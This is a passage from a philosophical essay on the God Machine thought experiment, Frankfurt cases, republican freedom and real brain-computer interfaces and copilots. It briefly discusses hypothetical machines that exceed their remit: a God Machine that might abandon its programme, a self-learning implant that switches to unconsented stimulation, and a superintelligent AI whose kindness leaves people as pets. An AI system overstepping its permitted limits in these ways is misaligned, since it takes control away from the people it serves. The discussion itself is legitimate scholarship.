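Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson introduced the computer in a 2012 article, *Moral Enhancement, Freedom, and the God Machine*. The computer monitors the mental states of every human being and can change them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. It intervenes only to prevent gravely immoral acts, such as murder, torture and rape. When someone is about to decide on such an act, or has just decided on it, the machine makes them change their mind or forget the idea. It leaves petty thieves and tax evaders alone, because Savulescu and Persson think interfering with freedom is bad in itself and can be justified only to prevent something worse.

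Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, explain the idea with a Frankfurt-style case. A "freaky mechanism" in someone's brain would force them to decide rightly if they were about to decide wrongly. If the mechanism stays idle, the person deserves full praise for deciding rightly. The God Machine would put everybody in this position regarding the worst crimes.

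Persson and Savulescu concede that a person with the mechanism is not free to do the wrong thing, and has even lost the ability to. They accept that the God Machine goes further than the law, since people can break a law and take the punishment, but they think the horror of the acts it prevents justifies this. In a passage quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a 2014 review of the debate, they say the absence of victims would outweigh any loss of freedom.

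They deny, however, that the machine would be a moral enhancement, because it would not strengthen anyone's motivation to do right. A would-be murderer would be as cruel as before. John Harris, their most persistent critic, treats this as a retreat in *Moral Blindness* (2016), because in 2008 they called for compulsory moral enhancement strong enough to ensure that nobody used weapons of mass destruction. But according to Young (2020), in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, they had already distinguished the machine from moral enhancement in 2012. The distinction is sensible because, as Sparrow observes in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, a sedative gas can stop an assault, but hardly anyone would say that it had morally improved the attacker.

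### Staying freely and being free to leave

Harris compares the freaky mechanism to Locke's locked room and says that the man inside is not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu agree, but say that he *stays* freely, because he deliberates just as he would if the door were open. Suppose he doesn't know whether the door is locked and could get up and check, but doesn't bother because he wants to stay either way. He freely chooses not to check, and it would be odd if whether he stayed freely depended on what he would have found.

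This is a good argument about how the man stays, but Harris's best examples are about what people can lose before they do anything. Suppose officials cancel your passport without telling you, and you never try to travel. Some seriously ill people hoard painkillers to end their lives if they need to. Suppose the God Machine swaps the painkillers for sugar pills, and the patients die without ever trying to use them. Or suppose that while Harris sleeps, it erases his ability to speak Italian, and he dies before he has occasion to use it. Harris thinks these people have clearly lost something.

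He is right, and the examples show that someone can lose a freedom without acting any less freely. But he is unfair to say that Persson and Savulescu seem to think people possess capacities only while they exercise them, since they say outright that the person with the mechanism is not free to do wrong. They disagree with him about how much that freedom is worth. His examples are less helpful on that question, because a decent person might want to use a passport, a lethal dose of painkillers or a knowledge of Italian.

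### Is the freedom to do wrong worth having?

Harris raised the objection in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), where he argued that the reliable ways to make people morally better are education, upbringing and general improvements in thinking. He took the phrase "free to fall" from Milton. *Would Moral Enhancement Limit Freedom?*, by Diéguez and Véliz, quotes a passage in which he says that "There is no virtue in doing what you must" and that good cannot be a choice without the freedom to fall.

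Harris says that both autonomy and virtue require the freedom to fall. The two claims seem compatible, as *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* points out, but they need separate answers. Frankfurt's argument is a strong reply to the claim about virtue, because if the override is never used, being unable to do otherwise is not why the person acts well. The argument does not settle whether a person under the machine is autonomous.

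Harris also argues that people need to learn from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people would still have theft and tax evasion to learn from. They quote Ivan in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who describes a couple's systematic abuse of their little daughter and asks why anyone should know good and evil "when it costs so much". Harris compares life under the machine to selling oneself into slavery, but they reply that it would be more like living under laws, because the machine would close so few options.

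Some religious believers think the freedom to do evil is worth the evil that results, and use this to explain why God permits evil. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, Thomas Douglas's reply to Harris, points out that even if they are right, not every intervention restricts that freedom. For example, reducing people's temptation to act against their own moral judgement might not. But the God Machine plainly does restrict it, so its defenders can't use this argument.

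Diéguez and Véliz argue that a person can lose some options without becoming less free. In their example, Jane has a dollar to spend in a shop with 99 items, and buys some chocolate. In another possible world, the shop also sells rat poison, which she doesn't need, and she buys the same chocolate. They think it absurd to call her less free in the world where the shop doesn't sell the poison. They add that moral improvement can make new options visible. A woman whose rival is making her life impossible might think she has to either kill the rival or leave the city. With less hatred and fear, she might be unable to choose murder but see that she could make amends.

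These arguments support moral enhancement, which Diéguez and Véliz set out to defend, better than they support the God Machine. The machine would stop the woman from killing her rival but wouldn't help her think of making amends. Jane doesn't miss the poison, because she has no rats, but someone who badly wants to kill a rival does lose an option he cares about. Persson and Savulescu are more candid in saying that he loses some freedom and that his victim's life is worth more than that freedom.

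Diéguez and Véliz also argue that a well-brought-up person who would never consider murder is no less free than a murderer, and that biological enhancement need not differ from a good upbringing. Sparrow, drawing on Jürgen Habermas, thinks the two do differ. Teachers mostly use language and have to be ready to give reasons that their pupils could challenge, whereas someone who alters another person's brain treats that person as an object, even if the result is the same. This objection is fair for people the God Machine redirects, since it gives them no reasons they could challenge, but it doesn't apply to people the machine has never redirected.

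### Could the machine work, and could anyone earn praise?

Young questions whether the God Machine is intelligible on the usual philosophical view, in which beliefs and desires lead to intentions, and intentions lead to actions. If the machine erased a man's intention to kill his brother but left his hatred and beliefs alone, he might form the same intention a minute later. If it erased the hatred, it would have changed much more than one decision. Savulescu and Persson could say that the machine intervenes as often as necessary, but a man who kept forgetting what he was about to do would be more than slightly restricted. This objection concerns people the machine redirects, and it doesn't affect Frankfurt's argument, which leaves open how the override would work.

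Young's objection about praise applies to everyone. In Frankfurt's story, Jones doesn't know about Black, but people in the thought experiment know about the God Machine. Young thinks people in our world deserve praise for not committing terrible acts, because they know they could have committed them. With the machine running, they would know they could not commit them.

A defender can reply that knowing about a barrier does not make it one's reason for acting. A father who would never hurt his child has the same reason not to whether or not the machine exists. This answers the question of what he deserves, but not how anyone could know it. The machine works without people noticing, so if a cruel idea occurs to him and he drops it, neither he nor his neighbours will know whether he dropped it himself, and he might deserve praise that nobody knows to give. The machine could solve this by recording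 its interventions and letting people see their own.

Savulescu and Persson also imagine "Freedom Lovers", who take a course of moral enhancement so that they will never trigger the machine's intervention. Young thinks Savulescu and Persson's notion of "complete freedom" is too stringent, and notes disagreement over whether Freedom Lovers could achieve it while the machine still runs. One reason for doubt is that they resemble slaves who have trained themselves to want only what their master allows.

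### The kind master

Republican political philosophers, named for the Roman republic, use the slave of a kind master as their main example. The master never interferes, but the slave can do as he likes only because the master permits it. Pettit says the slave is unfree because freedom is non-domination, the absence of anyone with unchecked power to interfere with one's choices. In his modern example, an employee who speaks out at election time is not free if her employer could fire her for it, even if the employer chooses not to.

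Sparrow applies this to the God Machine. The machine acts only against grave wrongs, but the same techniques could control people's motives in general, so he thinks it dominates everyone all the time. Sparrow says that by removing people's freedom to fall, the machine "removes their freedom altogether".

If the machine closes one option in a thousand, Harris objects to losing that one. Sparrow also objects that the other 999 stay open only as long as nobody uses the machine to close them. The same distinction applies to Ana. She isn't free to refuse a payment, and we don't need a republican theory to see this. Pettit's theory adds that she may be unfree even when she approves a payment, if she can approve it only because nobody has reversed the setting.

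But Sparrow is too quick to conclude from the machine's techniques that all freedom is lost. In his 2026 paper, Pettit says that domination is clearly objectionable only when it threatens people's *basic liberties*. These are choices that matter for living well in a particular society and that everyone can enjoy at the same time, such as speaking, moving house and making contracts. Murder can't be one of them, because one person's freedom to murder is incompatible with other people's liberties. Refusing the company's bills isn't one either, since the company could have given that job to a computer and left Ana's mind alone.

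So on Pettit's theory, closing these options doesn't necessarily dominate anyone. Ana should worry more about whether someone could give the component a new aim, such as choosing how she votes, and she can't learn that from its present aim.

The God Machine might even free some people from domination. Part of a master's power over a slave is the ability to torture or kill him, and the machine would prevent both. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) points out that Pettit himself once wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the republic he describes. But this would be a bad exchange if it replaced many small masters with one that nobody could control.

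### What if people ganged up?

Simpson argues that republican freedom is impossible. He imagines a slave with three masters, none of whom is strong enough to interfere alone, but any two could together. In his first case, one master wants to interfere and the other two refuse. The slave is plainly dominated, because he depends on both of them continuing to refuse. In the second case, all three are kind. Simpson thinks the slave is still dominated, since he would be wise to keep their favor.

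Everyone lives among people who could gang up on them in this way. The state can protect individuals, but only the people can keep the state in check, and they could gang up too. Simpson concludes that if freedom is possible, it must be compatible with relying on other people's restraint, so a free society needs virtuous citizens as well as good institutions. Niko Kolodny develops a similar objection in his 2023 book, and thinks the real wrong of slavery is that it makes one person another's inferior.

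In reply, Pettit distinguishes between it being possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with you and it being possible *that* some agent will come to have this power. Only the first is domination, but the second is a danger that should concern you more the more likely it is. Pettit adds that agents have power in the relevant sense only if they know about it. Strangers who have never realised that they could overpower you together do not dominate you, but the customers in a café full of hostile racists do if each knows that the others would back them up.

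He also denies that people who can check the state must be able to persecute individuals. He describes them as a team with ready-made plans for voting, protesting and going to court, but no plan for attacking a particular citizen. Similarly, the rules of the road let drivers coordinate to avoid collisions, but don't give them a way to coordinate an attack on cyclists.

Pettit shows that a mere possibility is not the same as a power, but his reply has an awkward consequence for Simpson's second case. If all three masters are kind, none could count on the others for support, so it seems that they don't dominate the slave. Yet a single kind master would dominate him, and it is hard to see why the slave should be free under three kind masters but not under one.

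Pettit's distinction is still useful for overrides. An engineer who knows she can change the aim of Ana's component has power over Ana now. An undiscovered security flaw creates only a risk that someone will gain such power. A rule that two managers must agree to any change falls in between. Neither manager could change the aim alone, but if the company has a procedure for acting together, they already form the kind of team that Pettit thinks can dominate people. The rule makes abuse less likely but may not end the domination.

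As Pettit reads Kolodny, by contrast, someone can be subordinated only to another human being, and only if they register that person's greater power in some way. So a component Ana had never heard of could not make her anyone's inferior. Kolodny accepts that being subject to an alien power may also be objectionable, but Pettit's theory explains more directly what is wrong with secretly fitting someone with an override.

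### Consent, an off switch and public rules

Pettit does not think that every restriction is domination. Simpson's example is a man who wants to drink less, so he gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes her promise to return it no sooner than 24 hours after he asks. She restricts his choices, but on his terms. If she made him wait because he irritated her, or because she thought it would do him good, she would be dominating him.

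The man is free because he keeps control of the arrangement. Agreeing to it once would not have been enough. Suppose Ana consented to the component because she needed the job, and her employer is allowed to change the component's aim at any time. She has then agreed to be dominated, and Harris's comparison with selling oneself into slavery fits her case. On the other hand, Sparrow accepts that people who alter their own motives may become more autonomous. At worst, he says, an earlier self tyrannises a later one, and people have a right to do that within limits.

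An off switch would give Ana continuing control, provided she knew about the component and it could not redirect her decision to switch it off. Otherwise she could never decide to press the switch. A delay of a day or so would not matter much, as the alcohol cabinet example shows.

The God Machine could not come with a personal off switch, because would-be murderers would use it, so any control over it would have to be shared. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could regularly review the machine and decide borderline cases. If people began to commit some permitted act much more often, there would be a stronger case for preventing it. But the ban on killing and torturing innocent, non-consenting people would be permanent, and so would permission for certain other acts. If assembly members were about to vote to change the ban or these permissions, the machine would stop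 them. Persson and Savulescu defend this by pointing out that democracies make mistakes, and give the example of Hitler's election in 1933.

Pettit sets three requirements for a state to avoid dominating its citizens. It must not fence them in, it must treat like cases alike, and it must let them contest its choice of laws through elections, courts and protest. If these checks work, people who lose a political argument have reason to blame bad luck rather than hostility from someone in power.

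The God Machine could treat like cases alike, but it monitors everyone on Earth, so nobody could leave its jurisdiction. A worse problem is that a machine that prevented killing might also prevent armed revolution. As Simpson explains Pettit's view, the final check on a state is the people's readiness to resist it, by revolution if necessary. The machine might therefore protect whoever controlled it from that check. Sparrow adds that an authoritarian government could use such technology to make its citizens docile. He thinks a society with institutions strong enough to be trusted with it would probably not need it.

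### Whose power is it?

Perhaps a machine can't dominate anyone because it has no will of its own, just as a roadblock can stop a driver without being the driver's master. Ana's component may still be an agent by Pettit's definition, which covers any system that reliably achieves a goal in varied circumstances, guided by its representations of them, even if it has only a limited set of ready responses. But to dominate her, it would also need the power to interfere *at will*, and it cannot decide to spare her or to start meddling with her vote. Simpson allows that machines might one day protect people without intending to, and so without becoming their masters.

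Harris thinks the God Machine would have to be capable of thinking for itself and might not keep to its programme. It might decide, for example, that visual and bodily pleasures lead people into temptation, and ensure that all future children were born blind and incapable of sexual pleasure.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, makes a similar argument about superintelligent AI. Even if such an AI cared about people, they would be like a kind owner's pets, because only its own wishes would restrain it. To leave them free, it would have to be *unable* to act against their interests. Sparrow doubts that anything with such built-in limits would be a genuine agent, and fears that its fixed idea of people's interests would diverge from theirs.

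Luck replies that most people cannot want to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. He also observes that Sparrow's reasoning seems to imply that we should not want God to exist, since God could interfere with us and we could not resist. Persson and Savulescu point out that billions of people are comfortable with the idea of an all-powerful God who reads their minds. This is a problem for religious believers who agree with Sparrow, but others can accept that such a God would dominate us. Luck is right about agency, though, so built-in limits are a possible solution if the designers choose the right ones and nobody can later remove them.

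The less a machine can decide for itself, the more its power belongs to the people who set its aims. Ana's employer has power over her if it chooses the component's setting. So does the manufacturer if it can change the setting with a remote update, even if it has promised never to use that power. So does the state if it can order the manufacturer to make such a change. Kolodny's "Can Do" test, which is whether someone would succeed in interfering if they alone willed it, could identify all three at once.

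The component monitors Ana even when it doesn't redirect her, and monitoring can create further power over her. If the component sends what it reads to her employer, the employer could use her private thoughts against her, even if none of her decisions are ever changed. Persson and Savulescu suggest that there may be no right to privacy, since nobody complains that God violates it, but this comparison leaves out the risk that a monitor will share what it learns with someone who has power over the person.

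Laws could limit these powers by forbidding anyone to change the component's aim or read its data without Ana's agreement, and by letting her enforce the ban in court. Pettit compares such laws to antibodies, which make a person immune just by being in the blood. If Ana could also have the component removed whenever she asked, it would be much like the friend with the key to the alcohol cabinet. She still couldn't refuse a bill while it was switched on, but the restriction would be on her own terms.

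## How close do real devices come to reading and redirecting a decision?

The thought experiment assumes that Ana's standby component can detect that she is about to refuse a payment, early enough to intervene, and can change her decision. Researchers have built devices that predict simple choices, turn attempted speech into words, or lift people's moods with electrical stimulation, but none of those described here could do what Ana's component does.

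### Predicting which hand someone will use

In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon and colleagues asked people in a brain scanner to watch a stream of letters that changed every half second. Whenever they felt the urge, they chose a left or a right button and pressed it at once. They then reported which letter had been on the screen when they made up their minds. Software trained on the scans found a pattern at the front of the brain that carried information about the choice seven seconds before people said they had made it. Scanner signals lag behind brain activity, so the true lead may have been as long as ten seconds.

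Ten seconds would give a counterfactual intervener plenty of time, but the sign predicts the choice only weakly. Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013), in *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?*, put the accuracy of prediction at 60 percent, where guessing would be right half the time, in a later experiment in which people chose whether to add or subtract two numbers. They say that the left-or-right studies did about as well. They also suspect that the software may have picked up information about the sequence of choices. Someone who has just pressed left may be more likely to press right next, for example, so a trace of the last choice could help to predict the next one. Soon and colleagues say they made sure that no information carried over between trials.

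Electrodes inside the brain do better. In *Predicting Action Content On-Line and in Real Time before Action Onset* (2012), Maoz, Ye and colleagues worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. Each patient played a game for ten cents a round. After a five-second countdown, the patient and an opponent each raised a hand, and the patient won if they raised different hands. In the live version, the experimenter was the opponent. Half a second before the signal to move, the system predicted the patient's choice and played a tone through one of the experimenter's earphones to show which hand he should raise to win.

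The live predictions were right 72 percent of the time for one patient and 63 percent for another. When Maoz and colleagues ran a more powerful version of the prediction system on recordings from seven patients, it reached 83 percent, or 92 percent excluding the 30 percent of rounds where its confidence was lowest. Accuracy fell with longer lead times, to about 65 percent at more than four seconds. The experimenter was a little like Frankfurt's Black, since he acted on a sign in someone else's brain, but he used it to change his own move, not the patient's.

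Even 83 percent accuracy would be a poor basis for an override. Suppose Ana's component relied on a sign that was right 83 percent of the time for both approvals and refusals. Of the 1,000 invoices on which she would approve 970 and refuse 30, it would catch about 25 refusals and mistake about 165 approvals for refusals. Nearly nine in ten of its interventions would force her to approve a bill she was about to approve anyway, and she would no longer be guiding those approvals. A single accuracy figure can also mislead, because a component that ignored Ana's brain and always predicted approval would be right 97 percent of the time but would never catch a refusal.

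### Does the signal settle what the person does?

Frankfurt's critics asked whether the prior sign settles the choice. In 2016, Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested this for the readiness potential, a slow electrical change in the brain that can begin more than a second before a spontaneous movement. Benjamin Libet had made it famous by finding that it starts several hundred milliseconds before people consciously decide to move.

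*The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review of the research group's work, describes the experiment as a duel between a person and a computer. Ten people tried to press a button on the floor while a light was green. They won a point if they succeeded and lost one if they pressed it after the light turned red. At first the light turned red at random, and people succeeded in about two-thirds of the rounds. Then the computer turned it red whenever electrodes on a person's scalp showed that they were preparing to move, and people succeeded in only about a third.

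But people could often stop themselves. When the red light came more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have begun, they seem to have cancelled it without moving. When it came later, they could not help starting to move, though they sometimes stopped before reaching the button. So the readiness potential does not determine whether someone will move. *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex* reports recordings from two monkeys which suggest that an animal can also delay a movement or revise its choice after the neural activity has begun to change.

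This turns the critics' dilemma into an engineering problem. An early signal leaves time to intervene, but the person might still have changed their mind without intervention. Once the person can no longer stop the movement, only about a fifth of a second is left. This doesn't defeat Frankfurt's argument, which needs only a possible case. Buffer cases avoid the problem because their devices don't have to forecast a choice. They would have to recognise a thought, such as Ana's first idea of refusing, which none of these experiments tried to do.

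The choices were also very unlike Ana's. People in the scanner had no reason to prefer either button. The epilepsy patients had money at stake, but the game rewards unpredictability, so they had little reason to favour one hand. In the duel, participants decided only whether and when to press a single button. John-Dylan Haynes, who worked on the 2008 scanner study, admitted this limit to *Wired*, saying that choosing between two houses or two jobs is not the kind of decision researchers "can implement very well in our brain scanners" (quoted in Why Evolution Is True, *The “free will” experiment*, 2010). Fischer and Ravizza's theory is about how a person's deliberation would respond if the reasons changed, and none of these studies changed the reasons.

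### Reading words

Speech implants are much more accurate. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports on a man with ALS, a disease that destroys muscle control, who used an implant every day for two years without researchers present and was able to work full time. Devices outside the skull are far less accurate. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity*, reports that scientists used magnetic brain scans to reconstruct memorised sentences as healthy volunteers typed them, with an average error rate of 29 percent of characters.

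The implant reads an attempt to speak, which comes after the person has decided to say something, so its 99 percent is not an improvement on Maoz's 83. Black needs to know what Jones is going to decide. An implant that reads attempts could still give someone a lot of power, because it could block or alter a sentence before it is spoken. But that would be like the hidden fault in Fischer's car, which blocks a left turn but not the decision to make one.

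### Devices that change a mood or a craving

Closed-loop stimulators come closer to redirecting people. They monitor brain activity and adjust their own stimulation, without a doctor deciding each time. In 2021 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, reported on a woman with severe depression that other treatments had not helped. When her device detected a pattern of activity that accompanied her worst symptoms, it stimulated another part of her brain. Her depression lifted quickly and the improvement lasted. In 2022 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania reported on two people with binge eating, whose devices responded to a signal associated with craving. Over six months, both had fewer episodes of losing control of their eating. These reports cover only three patients and have no comparison group, so they don't establish how well such devices work in general.

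Unlike Black's device, these devices act on a mood or a craving, which may affect many decisions, and don't select the outcome of any one of them. Someone whose craving has faded still has to decide whether to eat. The anti-akrasia chip, by contrast, produced Ana's refusals itself. A stimulator that weakens a craving may leave the person better able to act on their own judgement, so it could increase guidance control.

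Such a device could also reduce a person's control over herself. *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical patient, X, who consents to a self-learning device meant to steady her mood by acting on the same brain chemistry as her antidepressants. After several months, the device starts to stimulate her brain's reward circuits instead. This averts a depressive episode, but X becomes euphoric and impulsive and has less control over herself. Tesink and colleagues compare the device to a surgeon who has permission to remove a cyst and performs a second procedure while the patient is asleep.

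Their question is whether the device has infringed X's rights over her own mind. They assume for the sake of argument that it is a moral agent in a minimal sense, which requires it to act autonomously, interact and adapt, but not to be conscious or able to bear blame. The answer then depends on how the device is related to X:

- **Two agents.** The device acts on X as another person might, so it can infringe her rights.
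- **One agent.** The device has become part of X's own agency. The euphoria is then no more an infringement than a memory that comes to her unbidden.
- **A hybrid.** X and the device sometimes act together and sometimes separately, and the device can infringe her rights only when they act separately.

The hybrid view is difficult to apply because it is often unclear when X and the device are acting together. Shared action also seems to require each party to be aware of the other's intentions, and X cannot follow what the device is computing. The one-agent view has the stranger result that the more of X's mental life the device took over, the less it could wrong her.

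The case for treating a user and her device as one agent is strongest when the device helps produce many of her thoughts and actions. An idle component produces none of them, so Ana and her component remain separate, whether we call it an agent or a tool.

Tesink and colleagues doubt that the designer or the doctor infringed X's rights, since neither chose the new stimulation and a self-learning device moves further from its designer's control as it learns. They also reject requiring the device to consult a doctor first, because waiting could be harmful in an emergency. But the designer could have set a fixed limit on which circuits the device may stimulate, which would cause no delay. A designer who left out such a limit bears considerable responsibility, even if the device itself infringed X's rights.

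### Copilots

Devices that help people move often override them in small ways. Maslen and Rainey (2020), in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, describe a wheelchair whose user gives one of four commands (forward, stop, left or right) by performing a different mental task for each. The chair combines these commands with what it senses around it, so it follows walls and steers around obstacles by itself.

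How should such a machine decide when to overrule its user? Reddy, Dragan and Levine proposed a rule in 2018 that keeps the user's action unless its estimated value is too low. Let Q(*a*) be the copilot's estimate of how well things will turn out after action *a*, and let α be a tolerance between 0 and 1. The copilot accepts any action for which

Q(*a*) − Q(worst) ≥ (1 − α) × [Q(best) − Q(worst)]

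If the user's action passes, the copilot carries it out. If it fails, the copilot carries out whichever acceptable action is most like it.

Suppose a wheelchair is approaching a doorway, and the copilot gives these values to the five possible moves: hard left 2, slight left 9, straight on 10, slight right 7 and hard right 0. With a tolerance of 0.4, a move needs a value of at least 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the user steers slightly left, the chair goes slightly left, although straight on has a higher value. If the user steers hard right, the chair goes slightly right.

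| Tolerance (α) | Value needed | User steers slightly left | User steers hard right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Straight on | Straight on |
| 0.2 | 8 | Slight left | Straight on |
| 0.4 | 6 | Slight left | Slight right |
| 1 | 0 | Slight left | Hard right |

At a tolerance of 0 the user has no influence over this move, and at 1 the copilot never intervenes. In between, if the user's move is good enough, the copilot checks it and does nothing, as Ana's component does. Unlike hers, it has no fixed answer to enforce, since the acceptable moves change with the surroundings. Whether that makes its control more acceptable depends on whose idea of a good outcome the values represent. If a designer gave a high value to saving time and a low one to the user's wish to stop and talk to a friend, the chair would hurry the user past people.

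Other copilots contribute all the time. In 2025 researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested one with four people, one of them paralysed, who used scalp electrodes to control a cursor and a robotic arm. With the copilot, the paralysed participant hit 3.9 times as many cursor targets. He could also use the arm to move blocks to set positions, which he could not do without the copilot. His skill and the copilot's help were both necessary, so it would make little sense to ask what he would have done if the copilot had stayed idle.

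The table sorts these systems by how often the machine contributes to what happens.

| System | What it reads | What it changes | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner and hand-raising studies | Activity before a left-or-right choice | Nothing in the person | Prediction only |
| Duel with the light | Preparation to move | The light, so that the person can stop | Frequent correction |
| Mood and eating stimulators | Signs of low mood or craving | Brain activity | Frequent correction |
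| Copilot with a value threshold | The user's command and the surroundings | Moves that fall below the threshold | Idle standby if the tolerance is high, frequent correction if it is low |
| Brain-controlled wheelchair | Four mental commands | The path near walls and obstacles | Idle standby in open space, frequent correction elsewhere |
| UCLA copilot | Movement commands and the task | The movement itself | Continuous blending |
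| Speech implants | Attempted or imagined speech | The choice of words, through a language model | Continuous blending |

Only two of these systems ever stand by without intervening, and both act on a machine's movements. The systems that act on the brain itself are useful only because they intervene often. So the easiest part of Frankfurt's story to build is an override of someone's movements, which is the part his critics objected to least.

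### Why speech is different

A wheelchair user who wants to cross the room may be glad to leave the route to the machine. Maslen and Rainey argue that the user of a speech implant is in a different position, because they need control over the process as well as the goal. (They call control over the process "guidance control", following Steinert and colleagues. They mean the ability to adjust an action while carrying it out, which is not what Fischer and Ravizza mean by the term.)

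They argue that someone reaching for a cup knows what would count as success, while someone who starts to speak often has only a "hazy" intention, such as to disagree, and finds the words along the way. A device cannot take over the means of reaching a goal that the speaker has not yet formed. People also express themselves through their wording, so it matters to them whether they disagree gently or rudely. The more a language model fills in gaps and corrects unlikely words, the more it decides for them what they say and how they say it.

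Predictive text on a phone raises the same problem in a milder form, because the writer can see each suggestion and still has to press "send". Continuous speech gives the speaker no draft to check, so Maslen and Rainey want implants to distinguish speech from private thought, so that people don't voice things by accident, and to let users stop a sentence partway through. They accept that giving users more control may make the device less efficient.

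They acknowledge exceptions to the contrast between speech and movement. A thirsty person who asks for water mainly wants the water, and a dancer with a robotic leg would care very much how it moved. But the contrast holds for ordinary conversation, and their argument shows why a low error rate is not enough. An implant could produce a fluent sentence that served the speaker's purpose but was not what the speaker would have said.

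Maslen and Rainey count a sentence as the user's own if she would endorse it on reflection, knowing that the device had influenced it. The sentence must either fit her character or be one she could give other reasons for endorsing. By this test, a sentence that the device mostly predicted can still be hers, just as people sometimes find that a friend has said what they were about to say. But people also learn what they think by hearing themselves talk. Over the years, an implant could shift the views against which its user checks its sentences, much as the component's early redirections could teach Ana to trust doubtful invoices. She could not work out which words the device had supplied just from knowing that it contributes.

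### Who is to blame when the device gets it wrong?

In *Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Miller imagines Paul, who controls his prosthetic arms through an interface. At a dull meeting, his mind wanders and he pictures throwing a glass of water at a colleague. The interface mistakes the image for a command, and the arm throws the water. Paul is not to blame, since he did not choose to imagine the throw.

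Barry is a harder case. While standing on top of a skyscraper with a business rival, he plans to push the man off on some future occasion. The interface misreads this as an intention to push him now, and the rival falls to his death. Without the error, Barry would have given up the plan a moment later out of conscience. Miller compares him with Terry, who has ordinary arms, forms the same plan and then abandons it. The only difference between them is a malfunction that Barry did not control. Yet Barry had learned in training that such errors could happen, so he seems to be to blame for a death and Terry does not.

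Miller argues that Barry is not to blame for the death, because people are blameworthy for an outcome only if they could *reasonably* have been expected to foresee it. To foresee this one, Barry would have had to check his plans constantly in case the interface misread them. That would be exhausting, and unfair to demand of people who depend on an interface all day. Miller rejects the suggestion that Barry need only watch for violent plans, because the same error could affect many others. Carrie, for instance, plans to submit a false tax return after answering a text message, but her interface submits it at once.

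This is convincing about Carrie but less so about Barry. Even if it is unreasonable to expect people to monitor every dishonest or reckless plan, we can still expect someone with powerful robotic arms to be careful about planning a murder while standing next to the victim. Miller does allow that Barry should not shrug off the death. Barry might feel what Bernard Williams called agent-regret, the special pain of having been involved in a disaster that was not one's fault.

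Rathkopf (2024), in *Culpability, control, and brain-computer interfaces*, argues that we should judge acts done through an interface as we judge acts done with any complicated tool. Miller's cases might suggest that we have to find out whether the interface read its user correctly before we can blame anyone, but Rathkopf thinks this is confused. An example from an Oxford Uehiro Centre blog post supports him. Someone sends a brain-controlled robot out for groceries without thinking hard enough about its instructions, and it mows down 40 people. The interface may have read the owner's mind perfectly, and any blame the owner deserves is for carelessness, as it would be with a badly loaded lorry.

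Speech complicates the comparison with tools, because people can take what is said as the speaker's opinion. Suppose an implant voices an insult that its user never meant to say, and she knew it sometimes did this. Maslen and Rainey think she may be to blame for letting it produce a hurtful remark, but not for what the remark said. Her listener could reasonably ask her to be more careful with the device, but should not conclude that the insult was her opinion.

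## What do people judge when an override exists but is not used?

Frankfurt expected his readers to agree that Jones is responsible, even though Black's plan left him no alternative. At first, philosophers relied mostly on their own reactions to such stories. Researchers have since presented the stories to students and members of the public, most of whom agreed with Frankfurt. How strongly this supports his view depends partly on whether they accepted that the person in the story could not have done otherwise.

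### A theft at midnight

*Frankfurt and the folk* (Miller and Feltz, 2011) uses a story about a security guard, Mr Jones. Mr Green wants Jones to steal Mrs Green's car at midnight. Neuroscientists have secretly put a device in Jones's brain that will send impulses at exactly midnight, and these are certain to make him decide to steal the car. But Jones decides to steal it on his own at that same moment, so the impulses have no effect. As in Mele and Robb's example, the device doesn't have to predict the decision, so the story needs no prior sign of it.

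Miller and Feltz asked 52 people whether Jones could have done anything other than decide to steal the car. Those who said no gave him average ratings of 5.27 for responsibility and 5.40 for blame on a seven-point scale, according to Cova and Kitano's review of this research.

Cova repeated the experiment with 200 Americans recruited online. He asked whether Jones could have avoided stealing the car, and whether he could have done anything else at midnight. He analysed only the answers of the 179 people who said no to both questions. When asked "Is Mr. Jones morally responsible for stealing the car?", 163 of them (91 percent) said yes.

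These people also said that Jones could not have avoided the theft, so they can hardly have forgotten the device, as a defender of PAP might suggest they had. But the questions don't rule out a flicker of freedom, because someone could accept that Jones was bound to steal the car and still think that he could have left the decision to the device.

Cova also asked whether people had reached their verdict by comparing the story with one in which Green was absent. This matters because Levy had objected to the assumption that Jones is just as he would have been without an intervener. Of the 179 people, 46 percent said they had made the comparison. Among them, 94 percent held Jones responsible, compared with 89 percent of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant.

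When people explained their verdicts, most said that Jones had made a choice or had acted on his own. Two coders sorted the explanations, and they never both classed the same one as a comparison with a story without Green. This supports Cova's claim that people don't need the comparison, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the story says three times that Jones decides, or might not have decided, "on his own", and people may have been repeating its wording.

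Cova and Kitano ran a smaller study with the same story. Of 40 people, 32 accepted that Jones had no alternative, and 94 percent of those 32 said that he *freely* stole the car. These participants seem to agree with Persson and Savulescu that someone can freely do what he could not have avoided doing. Their answers don't show that they thought Jones was free not to steal the car, which is the kind of freedom Harris cares about.

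### Do people in other countries agree?

Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues (2019), in *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?*, surveyed 5,268 people in 20 countries and 16 languages. A little over half of them read about Martin, who is considering killing his friend Adam for having an affair with his wife. Scientists have secretly implanted a chip in Martin's head. They agree to let him decide for himself, but if he decides against the murder, they will use the chip to change his mind. Martin decides to kill Adam and does so, and the scientists never interfere.

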